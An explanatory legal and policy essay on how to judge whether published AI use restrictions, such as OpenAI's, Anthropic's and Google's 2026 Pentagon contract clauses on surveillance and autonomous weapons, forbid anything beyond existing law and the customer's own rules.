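# How to Tell Whether a Published AI Use Restriction Constrains Anyone

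## What AI use restrictions are and what it means for one to bind

An AI use restriction is a published or contractual statement that people may not use an AI system for some purpose, or may do so only under stated conditions. Companies that develop AI models post these restrictions on their websites and write them into contracts. Governments put them into orders to their own agencies and sometimes into law. Some restrictions stop users from doing something they could otherwise do, while others repeat what the law or the user's own rules already required, so removing them would change nobody's conduct. Both kinds use phrases like "shall not", so the wording is a poor guide to which kind a restriction is.

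The difference became a public dispute in early 2026. In a January strategy memo, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, ordered that all its contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). This language would let it use the systems for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop two exceptions, as its chief executive explained in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Its competitor OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and, according to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), tied its limits to existing law and department policy.

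### The documents and whom they address

Company principles are the loosest of the documents. A developer writes them to tell the public what it will and will not support, then applies them itself. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI undertakes not to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", or uses that evade legal oversight. The company decides which proposals to approve and expects its decisions to build up into a kind of case law. Unlike a court, however, it can earn revenue from what it approves. Google's *AI Principles* are even more general. They commit the company to implementing "appropriate human oversight", a phrase open to many interpretations.

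Usage policies are a developer's general rules for its customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including businesses that build on its models, people who use Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. Anthropic can warn them, slow their access or cut them off. However, Anthropic may tailor restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for specific partners. When OpenAI revised those policies in November 2026, express permissions in existing agreements stayed in force, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The public policy may therefore differ from the rules that apply to a large government customer.

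That customer's rules are in a negotiated contract. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, describes US military AI as "regulation by contract", in which the rules come from separate bargains between the government and each vendor and, unlike statutes, bind only the signers (Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Outsiders often cannot read these contracts. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain about 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted (Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the Secretary of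 Defense that Congress still knew nothing of the terms except that they allowed all "lawful operational use".

Government directives are orders passed down a chain of command. The January memo with the "any lawful use" demand was addressed to senior Pentagon leaders, military commanders and the heads of defense agencies, although press accounts can make it sound like an order to AI companies. Such an order affects a developer only when an official insists on a clause in contract negotiations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that likewise directs agencies. They must ensure that no outside entity can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, and the burden of this will fall on vendors.

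Responsible scaling commitments restrict the developer itself. The developer promises the public that it will apply set safeguards, or hold back, when its models reach stated levels of capability or risk. Finally, statutes apply to everyone within a legislature's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed.

### The parties

The developer trains the model and the customer uses it. A customer of any size also has its own rules, such as a hospital's data rules or a Pentagon directive. These rules are its customer policy, and the customer can change them. There may also be an integrator, a contractor that builds the developer's model into its own product for the end customer. For example, Claude has run on classified military networks inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the contractor Palantir. Tillipman points out that in such a chain, the rights and restrictions may be spread across several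 contracts, and the developer's agreement with the government may not determine how people in the field use the model.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect or penalise. Another group is the people the use affects, such as someone whose face a camera picks out or whose location history an analyst buys. They are usually the reason for the restriction, but they are rarely party to any agreement, and in the classified deals they may never learn that a clause about them exists.

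One organisation can fill several of these roles at once. The Pentagon is a customer, but it also writes the directives its contracts refer to, and it belongs to the executive branch, whose lawyers say what the law permits. A shop that buys a chatbot has neither of these advantages over its supplier.

### Enforceable and deferential restrictions

Suppose a developer sells an image-analysis system to the operator of a football stadium, and the two are choosing between two clauses:

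- The operator shall not use the system for face recognition of crowds.
- The operator shall not use the system for face recognition that breaches the operator's privacy policy.

Suppose that local law permits face recognition at sports grounds and that the operator's privacy policy allows it "for security purposes". On match day the operator scans forty thousand faces. This breaches the crowd clause but not the privacy-policy clause, because the policy allowed it. If the policy had banned scanning, the operator could have edited it the day before and still complied with the privacy-policy clause.

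The privacy-policy clause is a deferential restriction, meaning that existing law or the customer's own policy fixes its content, so it forbids nothing further. An enforceable restriction forbids something otherwise allowed, and someone other than the user can detect a breach and act on it. The crowd clause meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on facts outside the clause. If the system runs on the operator's own closed servers and the developer never sees the video, the clause forbids the scan, but nobody but the operator will know it happened. So a restriction can be neither deferential nor enforceable.

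What a clause adds to the law also depends on the country. Where the law already bans face recognition of crowds, the crowd clause would add nothing either.

Real policies mix restrictions that defer to the law with restrictions that don't. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", which on its face defers to the law. It also bans tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition, which in many places goes further than the law. OpenAI bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces outright. The most common deferential restriction is a plain ban on illegal activity. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five AI providers' terms and found such a ban in all five.

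Terms that ban unlawful use are still useful because they let a provider suspend an account on its own suspicion, without waiting for a prosecutor. They change who may act against unlawful conduct and how fast, but not what conduct is permitted. When a customer sincerely believes that its plans are lawful, the dispute is usually over what is permitted.

### Five questions

Five questions are enough to place most restrictions:

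1. Does it forbid anything that the law and the customer's own rules allow?
2. Who defines its terms?
3. Who can verify that users are keeping to it?
4. What remedy exists for a breach, and who can use it?
5. Who can rewrite it?

A restriction is only as strong as its worst answer to these questions, because a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another. The crowd clause does well on the first question, but if the operator decides what counts as a "crowd", it may conclude that people filing through a turnstile are a queue. Even if the word is tightly defined, the clause does nothing if only the operator can see what the cameras do. If the developer can see the logs, its only remedy may be to cancel the contract, after the scan has taken place and with the loss of its own revenue. Even if the developer has a better remedy, the operator may have a right to amend the terms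 on thirty days' notice.

The fifth question relates to the first. If the restrained party can change a restriction at will, the restriction is closer to a description of that party's current plans, even if it forbids something today. If the developer can change a restriction on its customers, the customers are bound for now, but the public cannot count on the rule lasting. OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies has fourteen entries since February 2021, only some of them trivial.

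Technical controls are a partial exception to this. A developer can run a "safety stack" of refusal training, classifiers and monitoring around its model, and if a control blocks the forbidden use, the question of remedy becomes less pressing. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection available in the military deals, because they work at the moment of use, while a contract dispute takes months or years. But somebody has to decide what the classifier blocks, and somebody may have the power to order it off, so the second and fifth questions still apply.

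### Legalization: obligation, precision, delegation

Scholars of international relations faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did, because states sign many documents and some constrain them much more than others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three dimensions for describing how law-like an arrangement is. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actors, so that others can judge their behaviour under the general rules and procedures of law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

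Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any third party. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on European security, was moderately precise, but its signatories deliberately made it not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues rank the possible combinations, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least.

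Precision ranks low because vague rules can work well when a court or other independent body interprets them. American antitrust law forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could mean nearly anything, and courts have spent more than a century defining it. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such court exists, as in most international affairs, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. The second of the five questions rests on this point. The wording "appropriate human judgment" is tolerable if an independent body decides what is appropriate, but it constrains almost nothing if the user decides. A later article, *The Concept of International Delegation*, adds that precision and delegation can conflict, because precise drafting may mean that the parties have delegated little authority.

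The other questions match less neatly. Remedies fall partly under obligation, because a legal breach creates a duty to make amends, and partly under delegation, because someone has to hear the claim. The power to rewrite falls under obligation, which includes the escape and withdrawal clauses that states use to soften their promises. Verification appears only as one of the tasks that states may delegate to an international body. For AI, it needs a separate question because the use often takes place on a network that outsiders cannot enter.

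Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out the first question, because they treat the content of a rule, and how strict it is, as separate from its legalization. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means that a deferential restriction can score high on every dimension. A signed contract that forbids any use in breach of a named statute is binding and about as precise as the statute, and a court can apply it, but it forbids nothing new. In a footnote, they give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. These drivers will ignore a limit of 55, however exact it is, but "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40 if they take it to mean ten below their usual speed.

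They also mention an apparent counterexample. The World Bank's internal policies on matters such as environmental assessment become legally binding once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement. In that case the lender's policy constrains the borrower, whereas the stadium's privacy-policy clause applies to the party that wrote the policy. A reference to an outside document can bind a party as long as that party cannot edit the document.

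A theory of treaties has little to offer on contracts with ordinary commercial customers, because courts are readily available. The military agreements look more like treaties, even though they are between American companies and their own government. Tillipman describes the government there as "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". If the deals are other transaction agreements, a type of US government agreement outside the standard procurement rules, then the only procedures for disputes are those the parties negotiated.

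Abbott and colleagues do not claim that actors obey only highly legalized rules. Reciprocity and reputation also matter, and the OpenAI agreement offers some evidence of this. Within days of signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon added explicit language on domestic surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to a formal legal review. Such pressure can influence a company even if its restriction would fail most of the five questions. Here, the public was responding to contract language that OpenAI had chosen to publish. It would have much less information to respond to if the issue were a particular use of the model on a classified network.

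## Does the restriction forbid anything the law and the customer's own rules allow?

Set notation makes this question exact. Take all the uses a customer could make of an AI system, in enough detail to say who does what to whom. Let R be the uses the restriction forbids, L the uses the law forbids, and P the uses the customer's own policy forbids. What the restriction adds is then

R − (L ∪ P),

which means the uses that are in R but in neither L nor P. Call this set the remainder. If it is empty, the restriction is deferential. The stadium's crowd clause has the match-day scan in its remainder, while the privacy-policy clause has an empty one, because its R is a part of P by construction.

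A restriction can forbid uses that the law and the customer's own rules allow, yet have no practical effect because the customer doesn't want those uses. For example, a clause that forbids a bakery to grade exams with its chatbot adds to the law but doesn't affect a bakery with no interest in grading exams. The restriction matters if it forbids uses the customer might want, and the best evidence of those is often what the customer fights over in negotiation.

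L and P are harder to separate for a government customer than for a stadium. An executive order binds a department much as a law does, but the president can replace it without asking Congress. Whether such an order counts as L or P has little effect on the remainder but a large effect on how easily the government can change what the restriction refers to.

### Fixed and moving references

Laws and policies change, so L and P need dates. Let L₀ and P₀ be the sets on the day of signing, and Lₜ and Pₜ the sets on some later day t.

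A restriction with a moving reference forbids only what the law or the customer's policy forbids on the day of use. R therefore always lies inside Lₜ ∪ Pₜ, and the remainder is empty, however often the customer rewrites its policy.

A fixed reference forbids what the law or the policy forbade on the day of signing, so R lies inside L₀ ∪ P₀ and stays there. On the first day, this also adds nothing. If the customer later deletes a rule, the uses it covered drop out of Pₜ but stay in R, and those that no law forbids become the remainder. A fixed reference therefore protects against the customer loosening its rules. If the customer tightens them, it has to obey the tighter version anyway, and the reference adds nothing.

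The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are changing in this way. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and ordered a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary that an update which "significantly reduces safeguards" would risk friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In late July, an article in Just Security described the update as still pending. A contract that refers to the directive therefore needs to specify which version applies.

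Congress could also move a rule from the department's policy (P) into law (L). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that the directive already contains this standard. If the bill passed, a restriction that follows the current version of the standard would still add nothing, but the Pentagon could no longer weaken the standard by itself.

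### OpenAI's February agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract language it agreed with the Pentagon in February 2026. They begin by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols".

A permission forbids nothing, so only the proviso can contribute to R. Applicable law is L. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, a critique published by the AI lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) take "operational requirements" to mean whatever the department's operations require, which would restrict nobody. They find the protocols the fuzziest item because none are established yet, and they think it would be hard to argue that the military isn't allowed to set its own. If the military can set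 them, the protocols belong to P.

Under the next clause, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Law, regulation or Department policy already forbids those uses, so this restriction forbids nothing more. The same is true of the rest of the clause, which bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions only if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities".

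For weapons, R may be nearly empty even before anything is subtracted from it. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* notes that Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval before the use of force, only appropriate human judgment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never "requires human control" in the contract's sense. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also exempts autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. But in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If the department sincerely reads its policy that way, R is larger, but P is larger by the same amount, so the remainder is still empty.

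The first paragraph ends by citing "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment, to ensure that the systems perform as intended in realistic environments. This rule was already in P on the day of signing, so citing it added no new restriction then. But the directive's date is the only thing in the February text that looks like a fixed reference.

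The second paragraph is about surveillance. When the department handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with:

- the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches
- the National Security Act of 1947
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA
- Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work
- "applicable DoD directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose"

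The department already had to comply with all of these before it had any dealings with OpenAI. The paragraph then bans "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". This is hard to parse, but presumably monitoring that the authorities permit does not count as unconstrained, so the ban covers only what they already forbid. Finally, the department may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That Act limits the use of the military to enforce domestic law. This clause is purely deferential, since it forbids exactly what the law forbids.

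The February text set no limit on data the government buys. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that US authorities may lawfully buy information about people from data brokers, and that letting AI analyse massive amounts of it could in effect be mass surveillance. The Decoder reports that Amodei had made the same point in a television interview, adding that such analysis "was just never useful before the era of AI". Such analysis is outside L, and the February clauses did not put it in R.

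On the day of signing, then, the published clauses had an empty remainder. Several lawyers came to the same view. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, saw only two real restrictions on the department, that it must follow the law and that it must follow its own policy, and pointed out that it can change its policy whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the language after the "all lawful use" permission as mostly "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought that reading was right. (Carson co-founded a political group that The Intercept (2026) reports is partly funded by Anthropic.)

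### The amendment of 2 March

After the backlash, OpenAI published two more sentences. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws", lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA as examples, and bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and states that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of these people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

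Suppose an analyst buys phone-location records from a broker and has the model follow twelve named Americans for a month. If Jain is right, buying and analysing the records is lawful. But this is deliberate tracking of US persons with commercially acquired data, so it is in R in the ordinary sense of the words, and the remainder now has something in it. Carson agreed, in comments that the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Carson wrote that the language goes beyond current law and adds a needed restriction if the parties carry it out in good faith.

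The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could undo this. Tillipman says it may make the prohibition conditional on those laws, or may just reinforce the prohibition. She thinks the agreement's structure suggests that the prohibition refers back to authorities the Pentagon interprets, rather than being an independent ban. If the sentence bars only surveillance that the listed laws already bar, R falls back inside L and the restriction gives the twelve Americans no added protection.

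However, this reading does not fit the second sentence well. If the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, and buying data is lawful, the words about commercially acquired information would have almost no effect. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every phrase some effect, and here that would favour OpenAI.

The word "intentionally" is the more serious problem. Tillipman warns that compliance may come to depend on how the department describes a task rather than on what the system does. Suppose the analyst asks which phones were near a foreign embassy in Washington last week, and the results include three hundred Americans. R probably doesn't prohibit this use, because the stated purpose was to find foreign officials and the Americans turned up incidentally. Much bulk analysis works this way, starting from a place or a pattern and producing names only at the end. Tillipman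 thinks the qualifier may negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover such foreseeable outputs or has procedures for dealing with them.

Carson also tried to read the amendment as a hostile Pentagon lawyer would. FISA's technical definition of surveillance involves intercepting communications, so the lawyer would argue that analysing purchased records isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity with a target, which would exclude a one-off question about who in Tulsa visited a mosque and booked a trip to New York. The lawyer would also point out that the amendment says "the Department understands" rather than the stronger "this limitation prohibits". Carson thought that "maybe" someone would really interpret the contract this way.

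Beyond what the law and the customer's own rules already forbid, the restriction probably bans only following particular Americans over time with bought data. That ban is narrower than OpenAI's own summary, which leaves out the word "intentionally", but it adds more than the February text did.

The negotiations with Anthropic give some reason for caution about even this much. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon insisted at the last minute on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, and Anthropic would not agree. Yet a few days later the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's sentence about commercial data. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI more or had reconsidered, but it may also have thought that the sentence still allowed most of this analysis.

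Along with the amendment, OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. If this limit is in the contract, it adds a good deal to what the law requires. The law does not stop the NSA from using a commercial language model, and nobody would need to define surveillance to know whether the NSA was using one.

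The exclusion may not be in the contract, though. OpenAI described it in its announcement but did not include it among the clauses it quoted. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained it, since it would keep the tools from agencies doing urgent analysis for the war with Iran. OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a follow-on modification", as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A modification sounds like less of an obstacle. The exclusion may also describe only what the Pentagon has bought so far. If a customer orders software for one office, having to place another order for the next office is not a restriction on use.

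### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

In response to the charge that the Pentagon can simply change its policies, OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its systems must meet today's standards even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, was asked on X whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use. She replied that OpenAI intended it to mean the law at signing. If that is what the contract means, the rules it refers to are fixed, and it would add a restriction as soon as the Pentagon loosened one of them.

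Howard and Versweyveld argue that "applicable law" does not mean the law at signing. They note that the clause on directing weapons contains no date. In their view, the sentence that does contain one only describes what a directive requires and does not make the directive part of the contract. They also note that lawyers who want only the laws in force at signing to govern an agreement can add a freezing clause, also called a stabilisation clause, which would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already had that meaning. Such clauses occur mainly in international investment contracts, and the experts they spoke to could not recall seeing one in US government procurement.

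The names of the statutes don't support OpenAI's position either. FISA's usual name includes "1978", but Congress has amended the act many times since, and nobody thinks the contract holds the Pentagon to the 1978 version.

Their remaining arguments rely on legal doctrine, beginning with supervening illegality, the principle that a later law can make a valid contract unenforceable. They cite the commentary to section 264 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. According to that commentary, lawfulness is assessed when performance is due. Their main example is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley*, a 1911 Supreme Court case. In 1871 the railroad had given the Mottleys free passes for life to settle a claim for injuries. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring them, and the Mottleys sued and lost.

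They also cite cases on the government's power to legislate despite earlier bargains. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), the Court upheld a state's ban on lotteries, enacted a year after the state had granted a lottery company a charter. *Boston Beer Co. v. Massachusetts* (1877) reached a similar result for a charter to make malt liquor. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Court let a state apply a new statute to contracts signed before it existed.

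These cases show that an old contract is no defence against a new prohibition, but OpenAI's claim is about rules that become looser, so the cases are not enough to support Howard and Versweyveld's argument. A tenant who has promised not to keep a dog is still bound by that promise if the city repeals its ordinance against dogs. Similarly, the Pentagon could promise to keep to the standards of January 2023 even if Congress or the department later relaxed them. Howard and Versweyveld say that such a promise would in effect constrain Congress, but Congress would be as free to legislate as before. The promise would limit only the department, and only in its use of one supplier's product.

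*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is more relevant. During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators encouraged healthy savings banks to take over failing ones and promised them favourable accounting treatment in return. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The contracts also required the banks to comply with "all applicable statutes" and regulations, and Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as holding that this meant the law as it changed over time. That supports their interpretation of "consistent with applicable law". But the banks won. The Court held the government liable for breaking its specific promise about accounting, even though Congress had been free to change the law. So *Winstar* also suggests that an express promise to keep to old standards could support at least a claim for damages.

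Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an express freeze would hold. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable for the effects of its "public and general" acts on its own contracts, and a federal appeals court has called it "inherent in every government contract". The doctrine could well excuse the Pentagon if a new law made it impossible to keep its promise. It is less clear why it should do so if the rules only became more permissive and the Pentagon wanted to take advantage of them.

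The doctrines allow an agreement to refer to the law as it stood on a fixed date, but the published wording doesn't seem to do that, except perhaps in citing the dated directive. thezvi largely agrees, and is very confident that the surveillance paragraph does not preserve current law but can see a case that the directive is fixed. Mulligan's statement of what OpenAI intended helps only if the Pentagon shared that intention, or at least knew of it when it signed.

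Tillipman is more reserved about the freeze. She writes that without the full agreement, the public cannot assess how the freeze would be implemented, interpreted or enforced. Her main objection, which applies whether or not the freeze exists, is that limits defined by reference to other rules leave interpretation to the Pentagon. Someone would still have to say what the January 2023 policy required.

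### What the unpublished text could change

A freezing clause in the unpublished part of the contract would settle most of this in OpenAI's favour. Howard and Versweyveld accept that there may be one but would be surprised, because OpenAI presumably published the language that best supported its claims. Other unpublished provisions could matter just as much. A definition of surveillance could close or widen the gap for purchased data, and a clause on which terms prevail in a conflict could let "all lawful purposes" override everything that follows it.

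The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the copy of the 27 February agreement that Biddle obtained. The papers released for Google and xAI contain nothing similar. There has also been confusion about which documents are contracts. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an earlier version under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed to the reporters that this was the executed version, told them within hours to disregard that, and said days later that it was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the language and never agreed to it.

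The status of the March amendment was also unclear at first. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited Axios' reporting that the parties had not yet formally signed the revised agreement. By September, an OpenAI spokesman was telling Biddle that the company's red lines were "reflected in our signed agreement". He listed them without conditions, including a ban on using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If the signed text has no conditions either, R is much larger than the published clauses suggest and the remainder is not empty. But the ban is conditional in the published clauses, which OpenAI introduced as "the relevant language".

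### An example: the customer drops a human-approval rule

Suppose that on the day of signing, a department policy requires an officer to approve every target before an armed drone fires, but no statute does. Eighteen months later the department deletes the rule, and a squadron lets a model choose targets and order drones to fire without anyone approving each strike. The strikes are lawful in every other respect. The model runs on a remote server, and The Decoder points out that OpenAI's insistence on cloud deployment would not by itself rule out this arrangement.

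Before the change, unapproved strikes were in P and the contract added nothing on any reading that works by reference. What it forbids afterwards depends on the reading:

| Reading of the contract | Are unapproved strikes still forbidden? | What the contract now adds |
|---|---|---|
| All references move (Howard and Versweyveld) | No. Department policy no longer "requires human control" | Nothing |
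| Only the dated directive is fixed (the case thezvi can see) | No. The date belongs to the sentence on testing | The 2023 testing requirements, if the department has dropped those too |
| All references are fixed at signing (OpenAI) | Yes | The deleted approval rule |
| The Pentagon interprets the references (Tillipman) | Only if the references are fixed and the Pentagon accepts that the old policy covered this case | Whatever the Pentagon concedes |
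| For comparison, an express ban on weapons that fire without human approval | Yes | The same ban, which no longer overlaps with department policy |

The express ban would stay the same even if the department changed its policy, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted. Mulligan objected to this comparison, arguing, according to The Decoder, that people who distrust the government's interpretation of laws and contracts have no reason to believe Anthropic's restrictions would have held up either. This is a fair point about enforcement, since a customer willing to misread a statute can also misread a contract. But the two kinds of clause still differ, because with the moving reference, the squadron in the example complies with the contract as written and doesn't need to misread it.

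If the law became stricter instead, all of the readings would lead to the same result. If Congress banned AI systems from directing weapons, the Pentagon would have to stop using them that way, and it could not rely on "all lawful purposes" in a 2026 contract. *Mottley* fits that situation well.

### What restating clauses are good for

A clause that forbids nothing beyond the law and the customer's own rules can still make breaking those rules a breach of contract. Without such a clause, a software supplier usually has no claim when the government breaks a rule. If the Pentagon reads an American's messages unlawfully, the Fourth Amendment claim belongs to that American. Outsiders have even less recourse when the government breaks its internal policy. The White House memorandum of June 2026 forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities",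 but its standard closing paragraph gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. Putting a similar rule in a contract gives the supplier its own claim if the clause is a promise, the contract provides some remedy, and the supplier may dispute the customer's interpretation. "Will comply with the Fourth Amendment" is clearly a promise, but the sentence about testing may not be one, if Howard and Versweyveld are right that it only describes a directive.

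A restriction that refers to the customer's own rules as they change still has some effect, because the customer must change a rule before departing from it. The size of the effect depends on how hard the rule is to change. A large department takes months to revise a directive and attracts attention from senators when it does, while an office manager can rewrite a privacy policy in a morning.

Restating the law in a contract is most useful where the law is unclear, because it commits the customer to one interpretation when its lawyers might otherwise have chosen a more convenient one later. OpenAI says the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. thezvi thinks the March language makes such an understanding potentially enforceable and gives OpenAI grounds for building its safety stack around it. A clause like this adds a constraint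 in practice even if the parties describe it as a restatement, but not where everyone already agrees on what the law forbids.

Another benefit is that the people who work with the system can learn which uses are forbidden. This benefit is probably small for most Pentagon staff, since they get their rules through the chain of command and few will see a supplier's contract. It could matter more for OpenAI's own engineers. Biddle reports that the February agreement provides for embedding them with the military, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Software engineers can't be expected to know the Posse Comitatus Act, but with a short list of forbidden uses they would at least know when to call a lawyer. This works only if they get to read the list, and when the user gets the system through an integrator, the list may be in a contract that nobody in the field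 has.

Lastly, a published clause can make misconduct more politically damaging. Critics can more easily accuse a government of breaking a particular sentence it signed than of violating the spirit of surveillance law. This works only if the sentence is public and clear and somebody finds out about the breach. A moving reference weakens the effect, because a government that has changed its policy can truthfully reply that it is keeping to the contract.

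Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure partly because it "appears to be an agreement rather than a constraint". If the public mistakes a clause that only restates existing rules for a ban, the company gets credit for a limit it never obtained, and there is less pressure on anyone to negotiate a real one.

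## Who decides what the prohibited words cover

A contract can forbid something that the law and the customer's own rules allow, yet let the customer decide what the prohibition covers. Suppose a police force licenses a model under the clause "The Force shall never use the system for mass surveillance", without defining the term. An inspector wants the model to go through every number plate that crossed the ring road in March. The force's lawyer advises that mass surveillance means listening to conversations, so the clause doesn't cover number plates. A year later the developer hears about it and complains, but the contract sends complaints to the force's head of procurement, whose decision is final.

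The force held all three powers that decide what this strict-sounding clause covers. It supplied the definition, because the contract lacked one, interpreted that definition when the inspector proposed a use, and settled the dispute afterwards. Many contracts divide these powers. In an ordinary commercial deal, both sides agree on the definitions, the customer interprets them daily, and a court settles disputes. If the developer runs a classifier on its own servers, the developer does much of the daily interpreting, because the classifier blocks requests before any lawyer sees them.

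The power to interpret matters most when the use is secret, because people can't dispute a use they don't know about. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that the words "illegal surveillance of Americans" seem simple, but that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what they mean. The magazine cites as a precedent the bulk collection of phone metadata, the records of who called whom, which the US government defended after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. By then the programme had run for years on the government's reading of a surveillance statute, which a secret court had accepted. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute did not authorise the programme.

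### The reported terms of Google's agreement

In late April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Outsiders know the terms only from press reports. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that this phrase came from a single anonymous source and that Google has never confirmed the specifics. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify the report. A Pentagon official did confirm the "lawful use" language in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to hand over the classified agreement.

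According to these reports, one sentence of the agreement deals with domestic mass surveillance and with autonomous weapons, "including target selection". It states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes, and it ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under the agreement, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it must adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

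The verbs matter most because they determine whether a restriction creates an obligation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, thinks "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal weight. On his reading, a use the phrase covers would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Similarly, a painter who uses a ladder as scaffolding when its label says it is not intended for that has been foolish but has not broken a promise to the manufacturer. If Bullock is right, it hardly matters who would settle a dispute over Google's sentence, because the sentence creates no obligation.

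The reported text doesn't specify who decides what oversight is "appropriate". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, notes that appropriate oversight need not mean having a human between the identification of a target and the order to fire. It is also unclear whether the qualifier applies to both purposes in the sentence. If it does, mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with appropriate oversight. Google probably didn't mean that, but its spokesperson's public statement has the same ambiguity.

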